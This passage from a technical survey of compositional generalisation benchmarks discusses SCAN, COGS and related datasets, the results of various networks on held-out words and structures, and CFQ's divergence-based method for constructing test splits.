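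The network's errors also suggest that it had not learned the rule. After training without "around right", it correctly executed "jump right after walk around right", but when given "walk around right" alone, it turned left at one of the four turns. A model that built the longer answer from its parts would also have executed the shorter command correctly, because that command is one of the parts.

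In all of these splits, a person chose what to hold out. Other SCAN splits use a formula to select test combinations that differ as much as possible from those in training.

### Simple models and the reversed task

Bastings and colleagues raised a different objection, that a model can do well on parts of SCAN with a very simple strategy. It can move a pointer through the command and translate piece by piece, counting repetitions, without keeping track of the actions it has already produced. To test this, they removed the connections that normally give a network its previous output. They also built a reversed task, NACS, in which the model receives the actions and has to produce a command.

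In NACS, the correct next word depends on what the model has already written. Four left turns can be "turn around left", "turn opposite left twice" or "turn left and turn left thrice", and all three are correct because Bastings and colleagues accept any command that produces the given actions. A model that has written "turn opposite left" has to continue differently from one that has written "turn around left". The results for a GRU with attention show how much the cut mattered in each direction.

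| Split | SCAN, intact | SCAN, cut | NACS, intact | NACS, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| Length | 18.1% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 2.0% |
| "Turn left" | 59.1% | 90.8% | 55.9% | 16.9% |
| "Jump" | 12.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Removing the network's access to its previous output made no difference on SCAN's random split and improved results on the "turn left" split. Bastings and colleagues had predicted this, because without that access the network can't learn accidental patterns in which action follows which. They concluded that a near-perfect score on SCAN does not imply strong generalisation.

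The table supports that conclusion for the random and "turn left" splits but not for "jump", where the simpler network scored almost nothing. The simple strategy also may not be a rival to SCAN's relation, because SCAN's rules translate a command piece by piece. A model that does the same has learned what the benchmark was meant to teach. The objection is really that the relation is too easy for us to learn much from it about translation between human languages. NACS is harder, but it also requires the model to keep track of what it has written, so a low score may have nothing to do with combining familiar parts.

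Bastings and colleagues' criticism of the training procedure is easier to accept. Lake and Baroni trained every network for a fixed number of steps. Bastings and colleagues instead set aside 10% of the training examples as a validation set and used it to decide when to stop training. The GRU with attention reached 12.5% on "jump", compared with 1.2% for the best of Lake and Baroni's 180 designs.

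The gap was wider in a small translation experiment. Lake and Baroni taught a network the invented adjective "daxy" through the sentence "I am daxy" and its French translation. The network then translated one of eight new sentences correctly. Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment and averaged 70.8% from English into French and 54.2% from French into English, so a low score on a held-out word can partly reflect how the tester trained the model.

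### Networks built to pass

Researchers tried new designs to improve results on the "jump" split. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) tested convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together instead of reading one word at a time. They averaged 69.2% on the split. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) reported 98.8% for a method designed for such tasks.

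One of these designs shows that the improvement comes from separating word meaning from word order. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, built a network with two streams. One converts each word into a meaning without access to the words around it. The other reads the whole command and selects which word to translate at each step. "Jump" therefore has the same meaning in "jump" and in "jump around left twice", and the network can produce JUMP in both. Median accuracy on the split was 91.0% over 25 training runs, and accuracy fell when Russin and colleagues gave the first stream access to word order.

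Such results show that the training set is sufficient for a learner with the right assumptions. They are weaker evidence of how well the network would generalise elsewhere, because its designers built in the separation between a word's meaning and its position. The same network scored 15.2% on the length split, no better than an ordinary GRU. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) describes "jump" and "around right" as solved by specialised methods but still difficult for conventional networks.

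### More verbs in training

Russin and colleagues also defended the networks that failed, arguing that "jump" never occurs with another word in the training set, so a learner could reasonably conclude that "jump twice" is not a valid command. But the training set has three other verbs that occur both alone and in longer commands. Asking whether three verbs are enough to support a rule about all verbs is like asking whether 55 cells of an addition table are enough to support the rule of dropping the tens.

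Patel and colleagues tested this by changing the number of verbs. They added invented verbs that behave exactly like "walk" and removed other examples so the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared only by itself, and the test stayed the same. As the number of verbs rose, standard transformers and LSTMs went from failing to scoring almost perfectly. With enough verbs, a transformer did well after 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number. The internal representation of "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs, whereas Lake and Baroni had found no such similarity.

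Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, extended the experiment from words to sentence patterns. By type diversity they mean the number of different ways that the training data provide for building a phrase of a given kind, such as the number of verbs. They held out one item of each of three kinds and gave the model a single simple example of it:

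- The held-out verb was "jump", and they added up to 90 nonsense verbs to the training set.
- The held-out pattern for combining a verb with a direction was "opposite". They added up to 90 invented patterns, such as "walk avaa left" for turning left, walking and turning left twice more.
- The held-out frame took three phrases and put the second first, the third second and the first last. They added up to 16 frames with other orders or with repetitions.

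Combining five levels of the first kind of diversity with six of the second and four of the third gave 120 training sets. Moisio and colleagues trained 14 small transformers on each. They kept the amount of text nearly constant, except in one smaller set with no additions, and they drew no conclusions from that set alone. In all three cases, accuracy rose from about 0 to 3% with little diversity of the relevant kind to between 60 and 90% with much more. The held-out word was no easier than the held-out patterns.

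Some kinds of added variety could lower accuracy. With 90 added verbs and no added frames, including 90 extra patterns reduced accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%. The amount of text was fixed, so each new pattern left fewer examples for each verb. With only 10 added verbs, the same extra patterns raised accuracy slightly, from 3% to 14%.

These experiments show that standard networks can apply patterns learned from other verbs to a new one, contrary to one reading of the original result, but they need dozens of verbs to do it. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would manage with three, though English speakers already know that "jump" is a verb, an advantage that a network trained only on SCAN lacks. A high score after adding verbs also doesn't show that a network has learned the whole rule. Every pattern in the "jump" test still occurs in training with other verbs, so stitching could be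 enough here too. Moisio and colleagues add that accuracy usually levels off before 100%, that results varied widely between runs, and that they tested only transformers, with one choice of settings per experiment.

### Rules for holding out a word

The tester should search the training answers as well as the questions, because the test is much easier if the held-out word's action occurs in the answers to other training commands. The tester should repeat the search after any step that adds training data. One popular method creates new examples by swapping fragments that occur in similar contexts. Patel and colleagues point out that on SCAN this method puts "jump" into longer training commands, so the split no longer holds the word out of them.

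A test should include many verbs besides the held-out one, with the examples spread among them. A test with only three other verbs measures how a model copes with very little evidence, which may not be what the tester wants to know. Adding verbs that rarely occur does not help. Transformers struggled when Patel and colleagues gave 10% of the verbs 500 longer commands each, another 30% ten each and the rest only one. The most informative test varies the number of verbs but keeps the amount of text the same, to show how the score changes with the number of verbs.

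The command "jump" by itself is an unusual way to introduce a word, so a test can also vary that one exposure. Patel and colleagues replaced it with one longer command, such as "jump twice". Accuracy stayed near zero with three other verbs in training and was nearly perfect with 100. If a model fails with both kinds of exposure, the failure is less likely to come from treating "jump" as a word that can only stand alone.

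Holding out several words makes the test more reliable, because a single word may get a lucky or unlucky starting point in training. Patel and colleagues held out ten verbs, with 100 others in training, and their best transformer answered 94.5% of 77,060 test commands correctly. Repeating the training run helps for the same reason. Across 25 runs of the two-stream network, the median accuracy was 91.0% but the mean was only 78.4%, because some runs did far worse than the rest.

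*The test should include a control in which the word is familiar.* The control commands should have the same length and structure as the held-out ones, and the model should have met their words in other longer commands. For SCAN, Loula and colleagues provide this control with "jump around right", on which an LSTM scored near-perfectly. This shows that an LSTM can produce the required action sequences, so a failure on the same commands in the "jump" split must come from what training left out.

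*The word held out for choosing the settings should differ from the one held out for the final test.* A validation set drawn from the training commands shows when ordinary learning has finished, but it can't be used to find the settings that generalise best. Patel and colleagues varied the size of their transformers and found that every size did almost perfectly on the random split, while the larger ones did worse on "jump". Choosing the size by the "jump" score would inflate that score. A tester can instead hold out "look" in the same way, choose the size that handles it best, and train a new model of that size with "jump" held out.

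## Holding out grammatical roles and sentence structures: the COGS benchmark

SCAN's commands look like English but leave out most of its grammar. In English, the same noun can be the subject of one sentence and the object of another, take a modifier, or appear in a clause inside another clause. A test built on English can therefore hold out a grammatical role or a whole sentence structure, as *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) does. The model translates an English sentence into its logical form, a formula representing who did what to whom.

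Kim and Linzen generated 30,000 different sentences from a small grammar of English. They used 24,000 for training and split the rest evenly between a validation set and an in-distribution test set. They then added 140 entries that each give the meaning of a single word, and 15 exposure examples that each contain a word needed for one of the tests, which brought the training set to 24,155 items. The generalisation set consists of 21 cases with 1,000 sentences each. Each case has its own grammar, which produces only sentences of the held-out kind. All the cases share one training set, so a tester trains one model instead of 21.

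Eighteen of the cases test lexical generalisation, in which a known word appears in a known sentence pattern, but the two were never combined in training. The other three test structural generalisation, in which the sentence pattern is new.

### The hedgehog as object

In one lexical case, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, and every test sentence uses it as an object.

| | Sentence | Logical form |
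|---|---|---|
| Training | A hedgehog ate the cake. | `*cake(x_4); hedgehog(x_1) ∧ eat.agent(x_2, x_1) ∧ eat.theme(x_2, x_4)` |
| Test | The baby liked the hedgehog. | `*baby(x_1); *hedgehog(x_4); like.agent(x_2, x_1) ∧ like.theme(x_2, x_4)` |

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. In the training sentence, x_1 is the hedgehog and x_2 is the act of eating, because "hedgehog" and "ate" are words 1 and 2. The agent performs an action and the theme undergoes it. An asterisk marks a noun with "the". These nouns come first, and the remaining terms follow in number order. The symbol ∧ means "and".

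The test formula takes three steps:

1. "The baby" and "the hedgehog" give `*baby(x_1)` and `*hedgehog(x_4)`.
2. The baby does the liking, which gives `like.agent(x_2, x_1)`.
3. The hedgehog is what the baby likes, which gives `like.theme(x_2, x_4)`.

Training contains many sentences of this shape with other nouns, so a stitching model could store the pattern with a gap for the noun and put "hedgehog" in it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes COGS's lexical cases this way, as filling fixed templates. Some test sentences put "hedgehog" inside a second clause, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog", which brings the case close to Hadley's strong systematicity.

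In other lexical cases, the noun's role depends on the verb. "Cobra" appears in training only as an agent, but the test includes "The cobra froze". Freezing happens to the cobra, so the cobra is the theme. A model can't tell this from word order alone, because "The dog smiled" has the same order and the dog is the agent.

### The modifier on the subject

In one structural case, prepositional phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training and only subjects in the test.

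| | Sentence | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | `*cake(x_3); *plate(x_6); eat.agent(x_1, Noah) ∧ eat.theme(x_1, x_3) ∧ cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)` |
| Test | The cake on the table burned. | `*cake(x_1); *table(x_4); cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4) ∧ burn.theme(x_5, x_1)` |

The term with "nmod" links a noun to its modifier. In training, it always comes after the verb's terms because the modified noun is an object, which follows the verb. In the test sentence, it comes before them. A stitching model has no stored pattern with this order, even if it can substitute one noun for another.

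The other two structural cases test deeper nesting. One nests prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table"), and the other nests clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced"). Training sentences go up to depth 2, and test sentences range from depth 3 to 12.

### One exposure example or a hundred

"Hedgehog" has only one exposure example because Kim and Linzen wanted models to generalise from as little evidence as people need. They cite a study in which children just under three used a made-up verb in the passive after hearing it eight times in the active, and other studies in which adults learned a word's meaning from one sentence.

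Kim and Linzen then repeated the experiment with 100 exposure examples. They tested a transformer and two LSTMs, one reading the sentence from left to right and the other in both directions.

| Case | Transformer, 1 → 100 | One-way LSTM, 1 → 100 | Two-way LSTM, 1 → 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hedgehog", from subject to object | 31% → 86% | 18% → 91% | 5% → 93% |
| "Shark", from single word to subject | 17% → 83% | 3% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
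| Modifier, from object to subject | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| All 21 cases | 35% → 63% | 32% → 54% | 16% → 50% |

The change did not affect the structural cases, which have no exposure examples. The difference between "hedgehog" and "shark" is more informative. Weißenhorn and colleagues report that the enlarged training set has 39,500 items, which is exactly 24,000 plus 100 times the 155 additions, so Kim and Linzen seem to have multiplied the single-word entries as well. A hundred sentences can show "hedgehog" among many different words, but a hundred entries for "shark" only repeat the same fact. The transformer benefited from both the varied sentences and the repetition, but the LSTMs benefited only from the varied sentences. A tester who changes the number of exposures should record whether their variety changes too.

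### The original results and later training

On test sentences from the training distribution, the transformer scored 96% and both LSTMs scored 99%. On the generalisation set, the transformer averaged 35%, the one-way LSTM 32% and the two-way LSTM 16%. Accuracy on the structural cases was at or near zero. A transformer with almost five times as many weights did no better.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest and partly reflect the training procedure. Kim and Linzen stopped training when the loss on the in-distribution validation set no longer improved. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, instead trained a small transformer for 300 passes through the data and got 81.3% on the original benchmark. Their LSTM, also trained for a fixed time, reached only 32.1%. As in Bastings and colleagues' work on SCAN, the result depended on when training stopped, though here stopping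 by the validation set appears to have hurt performance.

The longer training barely helped with structure. Wu and colleagues' transformer scored 0% on subject modifiers, 0.4% on nested clauses and 8.4% on chains of prepositional phrases. A model that gets every lexical question right and every structural question wrong scores 18/21, or 85.7%, so a model can score in the eighties overall and still fail completely on new structures.

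### Whether depths of 3 to 12 are fair

People have trouble with deep nesting too. Kim and Linzen cite experiments in which people understood three to five levels of nested clauses, and a study of written and spoken language in which deeper nesting was rare. They nevertheless defend testing depths up to 12, arguing that English grammar sets no limit and that people fail on deep sentences because of memory limits that networks do not share.

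The first half of this argument establishes that a correct answer exists at depth 12. But a network that fails there may still have learned the rule, because it can fail for other reasons, such as words appearing at positions in the text that training never reached. This possibility made little difference to the 2020 results, because the models also failed at depths that people can manage. At depths 3 to 5, accuracy was 0% for the transformer, 3% for the one-way LSTM and 1% for the two-way LSTM.

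Length is a more serious problem, because the longest training output has 153 tokens (words, numbers and symbols), while the longest correct output in the test has 480. Of the errors on the nesting cases, 90.3% came from ending the output too early, and only 0.5% had the right structure but the wrong position numbers. The transformer had trouble with long outputs even without new nesting. On in-distribution test sentences whose outputs exceeded 95 tokens, it scored 13%, compared with 68% for the LSTMs.

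Wu and colleagues separated length from depth by joining existing training sentences end to end and renumbering their logical forms. The new examples were long but nested no more deeply than the originals. With up to 3,072 of them added to the training set, both the LSTM and the transformer did far better on the nesting cases and exceeded the best published results. Most of the original failure therefore came from outputs of unfamiliar length.

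Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023) tried another remedy in *SLOG*, an extension of COGS. They included depths 0 to 2 and depth 4 in training, so that sentences at depth 3 were new but no longer than the training sentences. They also added centre embedding, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) gives the scores by case. T5 and LLaMA are language models already trained on large amounts of text.

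| Nesting | New transformer, depth 3 / 5–12 | T5, depth 3 / 5–12 | LLaMA, depth 3 / 5–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 98.7% / 13.1% | 93.1% / 16.6% | 98.9% / 20.6% |
| Clauses at the end | 55.2% / 0.9% | 60.9% / 5.3% | 98.1% / 12.1% |
| Centre embedding | 0.0% / 0.0% | 64.1% / 0.0% | 50.7% / 0.0% |

The models could handle prepositional phrases nested to a depth missing from training if they had seen longer sentences. This is weaker evidence of a general nesting rule than it looks, because every phrase of depth 4 contains one of depth 3, so a model could get depth 3 right by reusing part of a longer pattern. Centre embedding gives a model less chance to do this, and the transformer without pretraining failed on it at both ranges.

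### What the notation contributed

The same meaning can be written in different symbols, and exact match penalises a model for errors in either the symbols or the meaning. Wu and colleagues therefore rewrote COGS's logical forms and added rephrased sentences to see which failures came from the notation. Each row below compares their own scores before and after one change.

| Change to the data | Case | LSTM | Transformer |
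|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "x" and the underscore from "x_3" | "Lina", from subject to object | 5.3% → 5.1% | 74.4% → 91.9% |
| The same | "Paula", from single word to object | 21.9% → 18.1% | 62.4% → 81.1% |
| Move some modified objects to the front | Modifier on the subject | 0% → 8.1% | 0% → 18.6% |
| Also insert "um" at random | Modifier on the subject | 0% → 8.7% | 0% → 20.5% |
| Add modifiers such as "painting the spaceship" | Modifier on the subject | 0% → 54.9% | 0% → 24.7% |
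| Also label them like prepositional phrases | Modifier on the subject | 0% → 88.7% | 0% → 82.7% |

The first change is trivial, since "3" identifies a word as well as "x_3" does. But in the original notation, a comma comes before "x" 44,846 times in training and before "Emma", the most frequent name, only 4,279 times. A network that has learned this pattern tends to write "x" where a name belongs. This may explain a result that puzzled Kim and Linzen. Their transformer scored 87% on moving an ordinary noun from object to subject but only 45% on moving a name, although names have the simpler logical form.

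Position numbers caused a different problem. Modifiers in COGS's training sentences always come late, so they have fairly high numbers, but a subject's modifier needs low ones. The correct formula begins its list of relations with a modifier term, and none of the models' original answers did. Moving the object to the front of a training sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended", gives the modifier low numbers without adding a modified subject to the training data. The transformer still failed on about four sentences in five after this change.

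The much larger gains in the last two rows have another possible cause. Sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" add modified subjects to the training set. When the new modifiers also have the same label as prepositional phrases, the test formula follows a trained pattern with "on" in place of "paint", which makes the structural case much more like a lexical one. Wu and colleagues concluded that the zeros came mostly from how COGS names variables, but their experiments support this better for nested phrases than for subject modifiers.

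Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, combines several of these changes and replaces position numbers with random ones. Its scoring ignores the order of terms and accepts any consistent renumbering. `table(46) ∧ sturdy(46)` counts as the same answer as `table(1) ∧ sturdy(1)`, but `table(46) ∧ sturdy(7)` does not, because it refers to two things. On subject modifiers, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. Both models did better when Wu and colleagues restored the position numbers, so the old numbering had made part of the task easier.

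Removing variables altogether can change the meaning. Wu and colleagues discuss a version of COGS that represents "A zebra needs to walk" as `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`. This formula doesn't specify that the two zebras are the same animal, so it would also fit a zebra that needs another zebra to walk. Models score higher on this version partly because they no longer have to track which mentions refer to the same individual.

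### Too little evidence about subjects

A learner that sees modifiers only on objects could reasonably conclude that they belong only there. Wu and colleagues point out that many languages treat subjects and objects differently, and that learners presumably discover some of these differences from what they never hear. The subject case therefore fails the fairness standard that Geiger and colleagues proposed. Moisio and colleagues note that COGS's other two structural cases also fail it, but they consider the standard too strict. They also reject Jabbar and colleagues' (2025) view that the subject case is ill-posed.

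In a collection of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found 13 statements in which a prepositional phrase modified the subject and over 100 in which one modified the object. The collection also contained many standalone noun phrases modified this way, such as "a disk from a game". Children thus receive some evidence that COGS leaves out of its training data.

In SLOG, Li and colleagues added 100 standalone phrases such as "the cat on the table" to the training set, which show that a modified noun can occur without a verb before it. The models still did poorly on modified subjects. The transformer without pretraining scored 0%, T5 0.8% and LLaMA 28.9%. The same models scored 42.5%, 53.8% and 71.2% on modified indirect objects, as in "Max gave a fish to a cat on a table", where the modifier often comes at the end of the sentence, as it does in training.

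Moisio and colleagues examined whether models struggle with the structural cases in COGS because its training data has too little variety in noun phrases. COGS has 403 common nouns and 100 names, so the training data has many examples of one noun replacing another. It has very few ways of building a noun phrase, so it has few examples of one kind of phrase replacing another. When they added more ways of building noun phrases, a transformer did better on subject modifiers. In their SCAN experiments, variety of the relevant type had helped with both held-out words and held-out patterns. On this account, structural cases are harder than lexical ones in COGS because the benchmark has many nouns but few phrase types. Lexical cases might be harder in a benchmark with five nouns and hundreds of phrase types.

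### Whether new structures require a parser

Weißenhorn and colleagues concluded instead that structural generalisation requires a model with a built-in parser, which works out how the words of a sentence group together. They compared BART, a pretrained model that writes its output token by token, with two systems that assemble a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts.

One of these, the AM parser, assigns each word a small graph of its meaning and combines the graphs with two operations. One fills an empty slot, such as the slot for whoever screamed, and the other attaches a modifier. The graph for "the cake on the table" still has the cake as its main node, so it fits every slot that "the cake" fits. The parser therefore doesn't have to learn from examples that a modified noun can be a subject. Hadley and Hayward's network had a similar advantage, since its designers had connected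 every object to both roles.

| System | Output | Modifier on the subject | Nested clauses | Chains of prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Logical form | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| AM parser | Logical form | 49% | 100% | 41% |
| AM parser with word distances | Logical form | 78% | 100% | 99% |
| LeAR, another compositional system | Logical form | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| BART | Syntax tree | 1% | 4% | 8% |
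| Berkeley parser | Syntax tree | 84% | 95% | 98% |

The last two rows are evidence against part of the objection about notation. A syntax tree shows how the words group together and has no numbered variables, yet BART failed on the same cases. It also failed when Weißenhorn and colleagues gave it the correct tree as input and asked for the logical form. Its errors suggest a rival strategy of forcing sentences with a modified subject into the familiar pattern with a modified object. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", it wrote a formula in which the baby screamed the tray.

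This is good evidence that a parser helps, but it doesn't rule out that other methods would too. The training set for the syntax experiment still had no modified subjects, and its nested sentences were shorter than those in the test. In COGS a prepositional phrase always modifies the noun just before it, but the AM parser learned this reliably only after Weißenhorn and colleagues gave it the distance between words. The scores in the table for the AM parser and BART come from training with 100 exposure examples, and this version of the AM parser uses word representations from BERT, a pretrained language model.

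SLOG showed that the AM parser's built-in rules help only with the structures they cover. Many of its 17 structural cases, 14 of them new, involve relative clauses or questions in which a phrase is far from the verb it belongs to. In "Noah saw the cat that Emma gave a cake to", for example, the cat receives the cake. The AM parser averaged 70.8%, compared with 40.6% for T5, 40.1% for LLaMA and 27.1% for a transformer without pretraining. But it scored 0% on relative clauses of this kind, because its two operations can't express them. On questions such as "What did Emma give to the cat?", it scored 29.4%, while T5 scored 98.5%.

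Wei replaced the hand-written rules with a small network that repeatedly updates each word from its immediate neighbours. The network averaged 67.3%, exceeded 99% on 11 of the 17 cases and solved the relative clauses on which the AM parser scored zero. However, it scored 0% on subjects with prepositional phrases. The method also still relies on parsing, because Wei used a parser with explicit rules to produce the network's training targets, and a similar procedure turns the network's output into a meaning. The result therefore supports the claim that a network can learn the rules of combination from parsed examples, but not that it can learn them from sentences and formulas alone.

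Wei also found that an average score can hide a sharp split between types of question. The network scored 41.4% on 1,000 questions containing modified nouns. It answered all 414 questions that were about subjects or in the passive correctly, and all 586 questions about the objects of active verbs wrongly. Wei attributes the errors to a lack of questions in the training set, but this can't be right as it stands, because Li and colleagues describe training questions such as "What did Emma see?".

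Training can also give a model some of the preference for structure that a parser has by design. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) tests a method that first teaches a model to transform the syntax of sentences. Two versions of the method beat T5 by 8 and 14 percentage points on centre embedding of depth 5 or more. These gains are on the notation without variables, so they don't show that the models could keep track of which noun a variable refers to. Together with the effect of more varied noun phrases, the gains make it hard to argue that a model needs a built-in parser. But no general-purpose network in these comparisons matched the best parsers on COGS's original structural cases with the original training set.

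### Which distinctions a learner has to ignore

Before training any model, a tester can analyse what a case requires. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (Maeda, Seiller and Oseki, 2026) does this for all 21 COGS cases. It gives each word an address, the path of roles leading to it from the main verb. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the address of "cake" is *theme*, and the address of "plate" is *theme, on*.

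They then merge addresses, treating different ones as the same, and check whether the training set covers a test sentence. Coverage has two conditions. After merging, some training sentence must have the same addresses as the test sentence, each the same number of times. Each word in the test sentence must also have appeared in training at its own address or at one merged with it. "The baby liked the hedgehog" fails the second condition until agent and theme are merged, because "hedgehog" appeared in training only as an agent.

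The merges in this table accumulate from top to bottom.

| Cases | Distinction to ignore | Coverage before merging | Coverage after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six changes of verb pattern, such as active to passive | None | 88–90% | – |
| Nested clauses | Which clause a word belongs to | 0% | 99.8% |
| Seven changes of role, including "hedgehog" | Agent, theme or recipient | 0% | 99.8–100% |
| Modifier on the subject | The same | 2.5% | 92.0% |
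| Five cases with single words, including "shark" | Which word of its class it is | 0% | 100% |
| Chains of prepositional phrases | All of the above | 0% | 22.2% |

For the chains, coverage reached 98.5% only under a coarser merge that also treated "in", "on" and "beside" as the same. That merge left just two sentence templates in the training set, so it would permit far too much. Maeda and colleagues use it to locate the difficulty and do not recommend it as a rule.

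Coverage shows what a model could learn from the data under a chosen merge, but a model may still fail to learn it. The six changes of verb pattern need almost no merging, yet Kim and Linzen's transformer scored from 38% to 99% on them. The addresses also leave out word order, because they come from the logical forms. In "The cake on the table burned", the cake is a theme, just like the cake that Noah ate, although it is the subject of its verb rather than the object. The change is therefore bigger for a model that reads the words in sequence than the analysis shows.

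The method is still a practical check on fairness, because the tester has to name the merge that a case depends on and look for support for it in the training set. There is plenty of support in the "hedgehog" case, since many other nouns appear as both agent and theme, but much less for subject modifiers, because no prepositional phrase in training modifies a subject.

### What to copy from COGS and what to avoid

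COGS's separate grammar for each case is worth copying. It guarantees that the held-out combination never occurs in training, and it lets the tester identify exactly what each error concerns. Case labels can still be too broad, as Wei's questions were, so the grammar should also record finer details such as the verb's voice and the role of each modified noun. Weißenhorn and colleagues recommend reporting structural cases separately, which matters most when a benchmark has six times as many lexical cases as structural ones.

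The tester should write the target answers in a notation that adds as little work as possible and score the model's answers by meaning. If the notation needs variables, the scorer should accept any consistent renaming of them. To check whether the notation affects the results, the tester can train the same model on two notations that express the same meanings. A large difference between the scores means that the test measures skill with the notation as well as understanding of sentences.

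Testers need to control depth and length separately. They can include long training sentences with shallow nesting, to give the model practice with long outputs. They can also leave out a depth between two trained ones, to see how the model handles a new depth at a familiar length. If they report depths of 3 to 5 separately from greater ones, readers who doubt that depth 12 is a fair test can still use the results for shallower nesting.

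Before holding a structure out of one role, the tester should make sure that the training data gives the model some reason to expect it there. The data can do this by including several other kinds of phrase that occur as both subject and object. None of these should have the same logical form as the held-out kind, or the model can pass by changing a single word.

COGS also doesn't test for overgeneralisation. The generalisation applies to every test sentence, so a model that extends every pattern to every verb gets full marks. In English, some verbs don't allow every pattern. "Emma donated the book to the museum" is fine, but most speakers reject "Emma donated the museum the book", although "gave" allows both. Kim and Linzen left such limits to future work. A test could include them by giving the model evidence of which verbs don't allow a pattern and asking it to reject sentences that break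 the restriction.

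## Measuring how new the test combinations are

SCAN and COGS hold out examples that their designers chose by judgement. Splits that looked alike could differ greatly in difficulty, as "turn left" and "jump" did in SCAN, and SCAN's designers had no scale for comparing them before training a network. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that calculates how much the basic parts of the examples differ between training and test, and how much the combinations of those parts differ.

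### Atoms and compounds

Keysers and colleagues call the basic parts atoms and the combinations compounds. Suppose the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets have the same atoms (verbs, names and question patterns) in the same proportions, but "who" goes with "directed" only in training and with "produced" only in the test. Other compounds, such as "who" with "Inception", appear in both sets.

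When a program generates the examples, its grammar rules are the atoms, and any group of linked rules it uses to build an example is a compound. A good test of compositional generalisation has high compound divergence and low atom divergence, so that the model doesn't fail because a part was missing or rare in training.

Both divergences use the same formula. Let p be a compound's share of all the compounds in training, and q its share in the test. The Chernoff coefficient adds up one term for each compound:

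C = Σ p^α × q^(1 − α)

The tester chooses the exponent α, a number between 0 and 1. C is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the two sets have no compound in common, and the divergence is 1 − C. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which weights the training and test sets equally, and to 0.1 for compounds.

Suppose there are only two compounds, A and B, with shares of 90% and 10% in training and 10% and 90% in the test. With α = 0.5,

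C = √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.60,

so the divergence is 0.40. With α = 0.1,

C = 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 ≈ 0.85,

and the divergence is only 0.15. The next table keeps the test set the same and makes B rarer in training.

| Share of B in training | Divergence with α = 0.5 | Divergence with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| None | 0.68 | 0.87 |

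With the lower exponent, most of the increase comes at the last step, when B disappears from training, so absence from training counts for much more than a change in frequency. This suits a test for memorisation, because a model can store a fragment it has seen only a few times. But frequency still affects real networks' accuracy. In Loula and colleagues' experiment on SCAN, accuracy on "around right" kept rising until training included 512 such commands.

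The result also depends on which compounds the tester counts. In the ten-by-ten addition table, each pair of digits occurs in exactly one cell, so if the pairs are the compounds, every split has a divergence of 1, including a random one. The measure is informative only if the compounds are smaller than a whole example and recur in many examples. Keysers and colleagues therefore start from a large collection of compounds and keep those with the greatest total weight. They give a low weight to any compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one, to avoid counting the same combination twice.

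### Building a split to order

The same numbers can guide the construction of a split. Keysers and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without planning ahead:

1. Start with empty training and test sets, and pick the first example at random.
2. Add examples to the two sets in turn, keeping the intended ratio of their sizes. Each time, choose the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets.
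3. Occasionally remove an example, so that a poor early choice does not spoil the rest.

A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split is built to maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The algorithm that builds these splits makes some random choices, so it can produce many from the same data. Keysers and colleagues made three for SCAN and three for their own dataset, CFQ, and compared them with older kinds of split.

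| Split | CFQ: atoms | CFQ: compounds | SCAN: atoms | SCAN: compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Longer answers in the test | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Longer questions in the test | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.380 |
| New answer patterns in the test | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| New question patterns in the test | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.240 |
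| MCD | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.734–0.736 |

In the two pattern splits, no test pattern occurs in training. Their compound divergence on CFQ is still below 0.01, because the new patterns consist almost entirely of familiar combinations. SCAN's length split has a compound divergence of 0.437, which confirms that it removes many combinations from training as well as long answers.

The MCD splits do not completely separate the effect of new combinations from the effect of length. Training answers are on average 73% to 84% as long as test answers on CFQ, and 63% to 76% as long on SCAN.

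### The results on CFQ

CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) contains 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies. The model translates each question into a SPARQL query for Freebase, a public database of facts. For "Was M0 a screenwriter", the answer is `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`. M0 stands for a name, so the model doesn't have to learn who anyone is. The question generator has 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and can produce questions as complex as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?".

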